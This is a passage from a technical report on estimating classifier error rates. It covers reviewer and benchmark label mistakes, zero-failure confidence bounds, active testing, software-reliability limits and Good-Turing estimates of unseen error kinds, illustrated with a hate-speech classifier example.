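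Different models share many weaknesses. AdaVision's topics came from testing one image classifier, yet a second one failed on 56.9% of new pictures from those topics, compared with 15.7% of ordinary pictures of the same objects. Ribeiro and Lundberg ran tests developed on Microsoft's sentiment classifier through Google's, and most topics revealed failures immediately. Shared weaknesses make old tests useful for new models, but they are also a reason not to use one model to grade another. The four current language models in Wang and Song's hate-speech test all contradicted the official label on the same 26 cases, although nearly all of these depended on how to define hate speech. If the models erred independently, each at a rate of about 4%, one would expect all four to be wrong together on fewer than one of the 3,728 cases.

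There is also evidence that a model can write tests that expose its own errors. In the AdaTest++ study, GPT-3 both suggested tests and answered them, and it wrote 64% of the tests it failed. This is possible because writing a sum is easier than solving it. But people graded the answers, so the result supports using GPT-3 only to write tests, not to grade them. ProbeLLM's web search and programming tool can correct a shared mistake about a fact or a sum, but they would help much less with a shared misjudgement about hate speech.

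Short studies suggest that a search guided by past failures can still find varied ones. A bilingual tester looked for English sentences that a commercial translation system would give the wrong gender in Portuguese. Working alone, she tried 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about family and professions. With AdaTest, she found errors involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates. The AdaVision users who found several weaknesses were told to change topic after 8 to 10 failures, so finding failures faster left them more time for other topics. A firm that let the program run without such a rule might get many variations on the first failure it found.

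## When the model and the human disagree, which one is wrong?

Every search described so far counts an error whenever the oracle contradicts the classifier, so it also counts the oracle's mistakes as classifier errors. When real errors are rare, even a careful reviewer can report more false errors than real ones. Tests with a fixed answer key have the same problem, because the key is a set of oracle answers written down in advance. In two 2026 audits of difficult tests for language models, the test was at fault in most of the failures that experts examined.

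### What a 1% mistake rate does

Suppose the advertising firm's reviewer checks 10,000 pages that the classifier confidently labelled benign, and 50 of them are hateful. She gives the wrong label to 1% of pages of either kind. She then flags 49.5 of the hateful pages on average, but also 1% of the 9,950 harmless ones. The firm can have a second reviewer read only the flagged pages:

| | Real errors flagged | False alarms |
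|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | about 50 | about 100 |
| Flags that a second, independent reviewer confirms | 49 | 1 |

With one reviewer, the firm would estimate the classifier's error rate at 1.5%, three times the true figure. The second reading removes nearly all the false alarms and adds only 149 labels to the original 10,000.

False alarms matter less when a search finds many real errors. In Beat the Machine, where trusted reviewers confirmed 27% of the disputed pages, a 1% mistake rate would add less than one false alarm per hundred pages. Reviewers' mistakes therefore make a good search's advantage over random checks look smaller. If the true hit rates are 10% for the search and 0.5% for random checks, the search is 20 times as productive, but with a 1% mistake rate the firm would measure 10.8% and 1.5%, a ratio of about 7.

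They also distort the standardized discovery ratio. On average, a calibrated classifier makes one error in 100 predictions with a score of 0.99, but the reviewer would flag about two. The resulting ratio of about 2 would wrongly make the classifier look overconfident.

A reviewer may also judge one kind of page more accurately than the other. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) gave a volunteer images whose labels were known to be right or wrong. The volunteer missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels but never rejected a right one. A reviewer with the same error rates would find about 36 of the firm's 50 hateful pages and raise no false alarms. Rechecking the pages she flagged would not recover the other 14, because she did not flag them.

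### When reviewers share a mistake

The second reviewer removes false alarms only if she makes mistakes on different pages from the first. Suppose 60 of the 100 harmless pages quote abuse to condemn it, and both reviewers mistake such pages for hateful ones. The second reading then leaves 49 real errors and about 60 false ones. A third reviewer using the same guidelines may well mislabel the same 60 pages.

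*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two language models that sorted documents into classes such as "riot", "assassination" and "other", using the same written instructions. Of 50 documents that belonged in "other", Llama labelled 15 as "assassination" and Gemma labelled 9. All nine of Gemma's mistakes were among Llama's fifteen. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of this would be about two in a million. The paper suggests that the mistakes may have a common source, and ambiguous instructions could lead human reviewers to make the same mistakes too.

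Reviewers also stop being independent when they see each other's answers. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) describes an expert who classified laboratory tests, often relying on their titles, and then changed many answers after seeing the evidence that language models had picked out. Many of the new labels were probably better, although in one case the models had found the relevant evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. But the revised labels are no longer an independent check on those models. The firm's second reviewer should therefore label a page before seeing the first reviewer's answer or the classifier's.

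### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used confident learning, a method set out in *Confident Learning* (2019), and then asked people to check the results:

1. A model estimates the probability of each class for every example, without having trained on that example.
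2. The method compares these probabilities with the given labels to estimate how often people label one class as another, such as tigers as cheetahs. This also gives an estimate of the total number of wrong labels.
3. It flags that many examples, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another class to the given label.
4. Five Mechanical Turk workers choose between the given label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. The label counts as wrong if fewer than three of them choose it.

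For the largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples. The table shows five of the ten.

| Test set | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed wrong | Estimated share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |
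| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.1% |

Northcutt and colleagues found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets. Workers checked the labels that an algorithm had flagged as likely errors and confirmed that about half were wrong. Some of the corrected labels were still wrong, even though all five workers had agreed on them.

The method also misses many wrong labels. Experts later spent over a minute on each of 1,934 ImageNet pictures, and rejected the labels of 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the others. Since the method had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, the true share of wrong labels may be closer to 20% than to 6%. More than half of the problems in the unflagged pictures were cases where both labels applied. If these are excluded, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of labels are wrong. This is close to the 11.1% that Guo reports from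 a complete relabelling of ImageNet, which accepts a label if its object appears anywhere in the picture.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers, but it changed the ranking drastically on the 1,428 pictures where the workers had agreed on a different label. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. If such pictures made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

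The way the pictures were chosen may exaggerate this reversal. A ResNet-50 model flagged them, and they were kept only if people agreed with its suggestion, which favours models that make similar predictions.

### Why confident disagreement exposes wrong labels

Confident learning works because a confident classifier that contradicts a label is some evidence against the label. Suppose a calibrated classifier has two classes to choose from, and the reviewer makes independent mistakes on 1% of pages. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong:

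| Classifier's score | Only the classifier is wrong | Only the reviewer is wrong | Chance that a disagreement is the reviewer's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.099% | 0.999% | 91% |

The firm can't use this table to overrule its reviewer, because the firm is looking for pages whose scores are too high. The white dog labelled "cat" is still a dog, however high the score. The table only shows which disagreements most need another reading.

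Agreement among many classifiers is a stronger clue. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet pictures on which all 66 classifiers in one group disagreed with the label. Of those with a clear relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the classifiers recognised. A developer who collected these pictures as examples of the models' blind spots would mostly have collected labelling mistakes. But by Guo's figures, the pictures contained only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels, so labels that some classifiers match also need checking.

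Confident learning flags label errors less reliably on some data. On CIFAR-10, people confirmed only 54 of its 275 flags, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch between the errors it finds and those people recognise.

Land and Bikel (2026) apply a related idea to tests of language models in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. If an answer key is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones. They searched the answers of 114 models for questions with the opposite pattern. GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. A mistake that strong models share could therefore make a correct key look suspicious and also lead GPT-5.4 to judge it wrong.

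### Checking only the failures

Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed texts about the minimum wage on which two models had disagreed with the human labels. The annotators were wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 disagreements and 10 of o3-mini's 35. The paper suggests raising the models' accuracy scores to 91% and 87.5%, but it did not check the texts on which model and annotator agreed, where both could be wrong.

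Guo measured how much correcting the labels changes accuracy on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures chosen because a model had failed on them. When he accepted the corrected labels as well as the original ones, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted only classes that people had found in the picture, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3% on a slightly smaller set. Under this stricter rule, the classifier gained from the corrections but lost credit for naming objects that weren't there.

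### Whose label counts?

Some disagreements remain after everyone has read carefully. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "A man is playing a guitar on a stage", one reader may conclude that he is performing for an audience, while another may point out that he could be rehearsing. Careful readers also disagree about hate speech, as the disputed cases in Wang and Song's test showed.

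Suppose six of ten careful readers call a page hateful, and the classifier labels it benign with a score of 0.95. Deciding whether to count this as an error requires a rule for inputs on which readers disagree.

| Rule | Verdict on the classifier |
|---|---|
| The majority decides | Confident error |
| A page is hateful only if eight readers say so | Correct |
| A page is hateful if any three readers say so | Confident error |
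| The score should match the share of readers who agree | Overconfident, since the score should be 0.4 |

The third rule may suit the firm best, because a client will probably object to a page that many readers find hateful. A website deciding what to delete might prefer the second. A written definition helps, but reviewers still have to interpret it, and somebody has to decide whether members of the targeted group should have more say. The firm should choose its rule before the search, because it could otherwise raise or lower the error count by changing the rule afterwards.

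Searching for a model's failures tends to turn up cases on which people also disagree. Guo examined 50,000 questions about pictures, each with answers from ten people. For 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer. The share was 66% among questions on which all six tested models were marked wrong.

Disagreement also depends on how fine a distinction the labellers have to make. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared labels from a panel of language models with an author's labels on 500 translations from Pali, a classical Indian language. The panel caught 85 of the 91 major errors. The author agreed with 73% of the panel's "major" labels but only 41% of its "minor" labels. The paper notes that the boundary between a minor error and an acceptable variation is partly a matter of judgement.

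### When the checker knows less than the model

As models improve, they make fewer real errors, but the people checking them may make mistakes at the same rate as before. If so, a growing share of disagreements will come from wrong reference labels, even when experts have vetted those labels.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems released in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used another name.

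The 59.4% rate covers only the audited problems, not the other 362. Even if none of those were faulty, about 16% of all 500 problems would be. Faulty tests can also make a model look better than it is. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning drew on release notes from its training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. A contributor to the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited it separately and estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable.

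FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the June update in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The AI-assisted review directed people to errors that the original vetting had missed.

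*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of questions from four physics tests. The experts checked all 250 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong in a preliminary run. The question or answer key was at fault in 143 cases, the grading in 95, and the model in only 12. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity in the form √6P/18.

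These 12 cases don't give the model's overall error rate, because the experts did not review answers marked correct. The experts also saw the model's answers during the audit, which may have influenced some verdicts. Still, a search that treated the original grading as correct would have reported about 20 failures for every real one.

Finding a real error can be hard even for an expert. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, a mathematician says that models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. A reviewer who checks such work quickly may accept it, and the search then misses the error.

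A stronger model could do the checking, but its accuracy varies with the material. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for wrong labels, and counted a label as wrong only when both models rejected it. On ImageNet pictures that classifiers had failed on, they found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they both rejected were wrong. On ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs, they found one of the 14 wrong labels that a human volunteer had identified. The firm would therefore have to test a model reviewer on its own confidently labelled pages, using labels that people had assigned without seeing the model's answers.

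## How low an error rate can a limited number of checks establish?

Suppose the advertising firm's reviewer reads 500 pages that the classifier confidently labelled benign, and all 500 labels are right. If the pages were a random sample, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of such labels are wrong. If a search picked them, the same result gives no upper limit on the error rate. Even with random sampling, showing with the same confidence that fewer than one label in a million is wrong takes about 3 million checks with no errors.

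### What a clean random sample proves

If a fraction p of the labels are wrong, one random check finds a correct label with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all find correct labels with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, if n is above 30.

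The table applies the exact formula to a system that makes ten million decisions a day, with reading costs of $0.10 a page.

| Random checks, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors a day at that limit | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 | $10 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 59,700 | $50 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 29,900 | $100 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,000 | $1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 300 | $10,000 |
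| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | $300,000 |

A classifier is likely to pass all n checks without an error only if its true error rate is well below the limit. The chance is 5% if its rate equals the limit and 74% if its rate is a tenth of the limit. A single error among the n checks raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, which is 0.95% for 500 checks.

For the firm, even 0.3% is a weak result. If 0.1% of web pages are hateful, as assumed earlier, a program that labelled every page benign would be wrong only 0.1% of the time and would have a 61% chance of passing 500 random checks. To show that fewer than one page in 10,000 is a missed hateful page, the firm would need about 30,000 random checks with no errors.

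The rule of three can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose the firm divides its pages into 50 equally common topics and makes 20 clean checks in each. The limit for each topic is 13.9%, so averaging the limits gives 13.9% for the whole collection. But pooling all 1,000 clean checks gives an overall limit of 0.3%.

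*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using a cautious upper limit in a later decision can lead to a bad choice. If the firm treated 0.6% as its best guess, it might hire reviewers for 59,700 errors a day when there were only 500. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the risk and updating that with the new data.

### Why a clean search gives no limit

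The calculation above assumes that every page had the same chance of selection. Suppose instead that a person checks only the 500 pages about family history in a pool of 100,000 and finds no errors. The other 99,500 pages had no chance of selection, so the result would have been the same whether 10 or 10,000 of them were mislabelled.

A search that finds no errors would be strong evidence of a low error rate if the firm knew that its search found errors ten times as often as random checks. But the firm would have to know this about errors that nobody has found yet, and a high discovery ratio in earlier searches shows only that the method worked on the blind spots it found.

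A simple model shows how easily checks can miss a blind spot. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of page, the classifier mislabels every page of one kind, and nothing indicates which kind it is. If the firm checks one page from each of 500 kinds, it has a 500/10,000, or 5%, chance of finding the blind spot. To have a 95% chance, it would have to check 9,500 kinds. In a system that makes ten million decisions a day, this blind spot would cause 1,000 errors a day.

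Most blind spots are harder to find than this, because the classifier gets some of the pages in them right. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of the pages in a region, 20 random checks there have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of missing every error. Reducing that risk to 5% takes 59 checks per region, so a budget of 500 checks would cover only eight regions.

500 random checks also have about a 5% chance of finding the one bad kind of page. But their results put an upper bound on the combined size of all the blind spots, including those nobody has thought of.

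### Choosing pages without biasing the estimate

The firm can check suspicious pages more often and still estimate the error rate, as long as it knows each page's chance of selection. The stratified sample described earlier does this by grouping pages with similar scores into bins. Under Neyman allocation, a standard rule, the number of checks in each bin is proportional to w × √(e(1 − e)), where w is the bin's share of traffic and e is its error rate.

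The rule needs a guess at e before the checks begin, and a bad guess can send the checks to the wrong bins. In the earlier example, the bin of most confident "benign" labels held 97% of the traffic, and 200 checks there found no errors. If the firm therefore guesses that e is 0 in that bin, the rule assigns the bin no further checks, whereas a guess of 0.1% would assign it 79% of them. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts the rule to language models and reports results close to those of an ideal allocation on several tests.

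Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, give every input its own chance of selection. For the firm, their method would work as follows:

1. A second model, the surrogate, estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong on each page.
2. A program draws a page at random, with chances proportional to these estimates.
3. The reviewer labels the page.
4. If the classifier was wrong, the error counts with a weight that is larger the less likely the page was to be drawn.

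If the program could draw the same page twice, the weight would be 1/(Nq), where N is the number of pages in the pool and q is the page's chance of selection. A page with four times the average chance would have a weight of 1/4. Kossen and colleagues never draw a page twice, so they use a longer formula for the m-th of M checks:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

There are N − m + 1 unread pages at that point. If each is equally likely to be drawn, the bracket is 0 and the weight is 1. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the errors found, divided by M. Its average over many repetitions equals the pool's true error rate, however poor the surrogate is, as long as every unread page has some chance of being drawn.

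A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose a pool of 100,000 pages has 1,000 doubtful labels, of which 200 are wrong, and 99,000 confident labels, of which 99 are wrong. The true error rate is 0.299%. The table shows what happens with 500 checks and the simpler weights. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| Share of checks on confident labels | Confident labels checked | Weight of a confident error | Standard error (percentage points) |
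|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (random checks) | 495 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 87.5% (the best choice) | about 438 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 250 | 1.98 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 1.40 |

With the plan in the bottom row, the five confident labels are all correct 99.5% of the time. The estimate is then about 0.2%, because it misses every confident error. About once in 200 attempts, one of the five is an error, and its weight adds nearly 20 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over many attempts, but the firm makes only one attempt. It would probably see a steady estimate of about 0.2% with a small apparent margin of error, and it could not tell from its data that a third of the errors were missing.

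This makes a classifier's own confidence score a risky basis for choosing what to check. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, Kossen and colleagues found that an image classifier's uncertainty underestimated some of its losses by orders of magnitude. (The loss here measures how little probability the classifier gave to the right class.) A group of separately trained networks detected most of these confident mistakes. In a test on pictures of clothing, choosing by the classifier's uncertainty was worse than choosing at random. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a different type of model that needs less computation.

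Kossen and colleagues also prevent extreme weights by giving every example at least 0.2 times the chance of selection it would have under random drawing, so no error can count as more than about five errors. With good surrogates, their method needed about a quarter as many labels as random checking on the easier image sets and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds labels from another model. In the simplest version, that model labels the whole pool, and the method counts how often it disagrees with the classifier. The reviewer's weighted checks then estimate how far this count is from the true number of errors. If the other model makes the same mistakes as the classifier on some pages, its labels don't help find them, and the reviewer still has to draw one of those pages.

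Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the variance of their estimate, and this limit doubles when the smallest selection probability is halved. Their confidence intervals are guaranteed only as the number of labels grows large, so the guarantee is of little use to a firm that has found one confident error or none.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reports that active testing typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random checks. The tests used Llama 2 and Gemma 3, which are old or small by 2026 standards, and one of the tasks was detecting hate speech. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88% of the time. The method did poorly in one test of film-review sentences, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the data. A wrong label on an easy sentence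 looks like a confident error, and such a sentence probably had a low chance of being selected and therefore a large weight if it was.

### What the pool leaves out

Reading every page in the pool would remove the sampling error, but the firm would still know the error rate only for the pool. If the pool is a random sample of 10,000 pages from the firm's traffic and every label is right, the upper limit on the error rate for all its traffic is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The firm can lower this limit only by collecting and reading more pages.

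If the pool isn't a fair sample, even that limit doesn't hold. A pool collected from English news sites in March contains no private forums and no insults coined in June. The classifier could get all of these wrong without affecting any result from the pool. The firm therefore has to keep drawing new random samples from current traffic, and each result applies only to the period its pages came from. The reviewer's mistakes also limit what the checks can establish, because an error the reviewer misses is counted as a correct classification.

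Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem in ordinary software. An operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

### Can testing show that a system almost never fails?

Aircraft software engineers need far lower failure rates than the advertising firm does. A common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

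Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of the system until it failed would take about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

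They also consider two ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program whose failure rate had dropped with each of six fixes, the extrapolated rate reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

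The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would again need an impossibly long test. The firm would face the same problem if it multiplied the error rates of two classifiers that might share blind spots.

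A classifier can be tested faster than a flight control system, because it can process millions of pages quickly. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can establish very low failure rates for some slow systems, but they note that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt is now whether the oracle and the test equipment can be trusted. The firm's main cost is likewise in checking the answers, which takes the reviewer's time.

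The main reply to this pessimism is that nobody judges a system by testing alone, since engineers also know how the developers built it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with test results, to work out how much this knowledge can contribute.

They begin with an observer who has no useful prior knowledge. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. The same reasoning applies to the firm if it starts out treating every error rate as equally likely. After n clean random checks, the chance that the next k decisions are all correct is

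(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

After 500 checks that find no errors, the chance that the next 500 decisions are all correct is 50%, and the chance that all ten million decisions in a day are correct is about 0.005%.

A short test adds little confidence, even for an observer with strong prior beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer initially believes there is a 46% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing. A thousand hours of testing without a failure raises this to only 50%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief, which therefore needs its own justification.

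A good track record justifies less confidence than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten projects. This also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure this similarity. Mathematical proofs can help by showing that some programs meet a formal description of their task, but nobody has such a description of hate speech for checking a classifier. A good record combined with a long test without failures justifies somewhat more confidence than either alone, but not enough to establish the low failure rates that aircraft require.

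In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini say that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, rather than evidence that its failure rate is below a particular figure. That can make a short test more valuable. Suppose an engineer thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1% of inputs. If 500 checks find no failures, she can be over 99% sure that it is perfect. But if the imperfect program would fail on only one input in 100,000, the same checks raise her belief only from 50% to 50.1%. The argument is also hard to apply to trained classifiers, since few people would give, for example, a hate-speech classifier any real chance of being perfect.

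Littlewood and Strigini add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on how low an error rate anyone can establish, although others often attribute one to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can gather. One practical response is to design the larger system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. For example, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow engineers to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, the firm could show its most sensitive clients' advertisements only on pages that a person has approved.

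### Splitting 1,000 labels

Suppose the firm can afford 1,000 labels. If it uses them all on random checks and finds no errors, the limit on the error rate is 0.3%, but it learns nothing about where the classifier fails. If it uses them all on a search with a hit rate of 10%, it gets about 100 errors to study but no limit on the error rate. With an even split, 500 random checks that find no errors double the limit to 0.6%, and the search finds about 50 errors that might reveal a cause.

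The firm can start with an even split and adjust it to its needs. If a client's contract requires an error rate below 0.5%, the firm needs 598 random checks with no errors and can use the other 402 labels for the search. For missed hateful pages, even a 0.3% limit is too weak, so the random checks mainly guard against a gross failure, such as a faulty update that mislabels 5% of all pages. The firm might then keep about 60 random checks and use the rest of the labels to search.

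The firm must keep the two sets of results separate, because adding the search's errors to the random sample would make the error rate look too high. If it plans to repair the classifier, it should search and make the repairs before drawing the random pages, since the limit applies only to the version that labelled them.

Developers can't establish a low error rate by repairing the classifier and drawing new random samples until one contains no errors. A classifier with an error rate of 0.6% has about a 5% chance of passing 500 random checks without an error. If the repairs made no difference, it would still have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

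## Can the errors already found tell how many remain?

A random sample with no errors puts an upper limit on the plausible error rate. When checks do find errors, their pattern can help estimate how many remain. If most kinds of error appear only once, many other kinds probably remain unseen. If two people search separately and find mostly the same errors, few may be left. Statisticians have turned both ideas into formulas, and a more recent method forecasts rare failures from near misses. The formulas tend to underestimate the remaining errors when searchers follow up on their finds or share habits.

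### Kinds seen only once

Suppose the advertising firm tries a new and rather poor classifier. Its reviewer checks 500 random pages that the classifier confidently labelled benign, finds 25 errors and sorts them into 11 kinds, such as abusive pages about dwarves. The numbers are invented.

| Times found | Kinds | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 7 | 7 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
| 12 times | 1 | 12 |

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds of error seen exactly once, divided by the number of checks. Here it is 7/500, so the next random page has about a 1.4% chance of being an error of an unseen kind. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). That paper uses the version needed here, which counts only the items of interest.

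The estimate works because any of the 500 checks could equally have come last. The last check would have revealed a new kind of error only if no other check had found that kind, which is true of 7 of the 500. If a kind makes up a share p of the pages, n checks find it exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that the first n − 1 checks miss the kind and the nth finds it. A further check would follow n checks rather than n − 1, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.2 percentage points here.

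The total error rate in the sample is 5%, so about 28% of future errors would be of unseen kinds. If developers could fix all 11 known kinds without side effects, about 1.4% of the labels would still be wrong. Developers can't tell from this estimate how many unseen kinds there are. There could be 14 that each cover one page in 1,000, or 1,400 that each cover one in 100,000.

### How far off can the estimate be?

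In 2000, McAllester and Schapire gave a confidence interval for the share of unseen kinds in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. A bound of this type follows from two facts. The true unseen share exceeds its average by more than ε with probability at most e^(−nε²), a result listed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). And replacing one page changes the number of kinds seen once by at most two, so by a standard inequality the estimate falls short of its own average by more than ε with probability at most e^(−nε²/2). If the firm accepts a total chance δ of being wrong, the two together give

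unseen share ≤ (kinds seen once)/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(2/δ)/n)

With 500 checks and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.4% + 20.7% = 22.1%. This doesn't help the firm, since the 25 errors found already give an upper limit of about 7% for all errors, seen and unseen. Reducing the 20.7% margin to one percentage point would take about 215,000 checks.

The bound is loose because it must hold for every possible mix of kinds. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error after n checks is about 0.61/n in the worst case, so the typical error for 500 checks is 3.5 percentage points. When every kind is rare, the typical error is closer to √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. That is 0.7 points for the firm's sample, so 1.4% is a reasonable rough estimate.

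The estimate performs worst when the classifier has a single rare blind spot, such as one covering one page in 1,000. This is the problem the firm cares about most.

| Times that 500 checks find it | Chance | Estimated unseen share | True unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Once | 30% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Twice or more | 9% | 0 | 0 |

The estimate and the true value both average 0.06%, but they agree in only 9% of samples. More data helps with a particular blind spot, but there will always be rarer ones. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about how common each kind is, no method can guarantee an estimate of the unseen share that is accurate relative to its size, however large the sample.

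### When the search reacts to what it finds

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimates to software testing. It compared fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail, to ecologists surveying insects in a rain forest. A "species" can be an error or any other behaviour, such as a path through the tested software's code, so testers can use the method before they have found any errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimated chance of seeing any new behaviour is then an upper bound on the chance of exposing an error.

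The firm could do the same by counting topics. If 500 checks found no errors, but 40 of the pages were each the only one on their topic, the chance that the next page is on a new topic would be about 8%. That is a much weaker result than the 0.6% limit that an error-free random sample of this size already gives.

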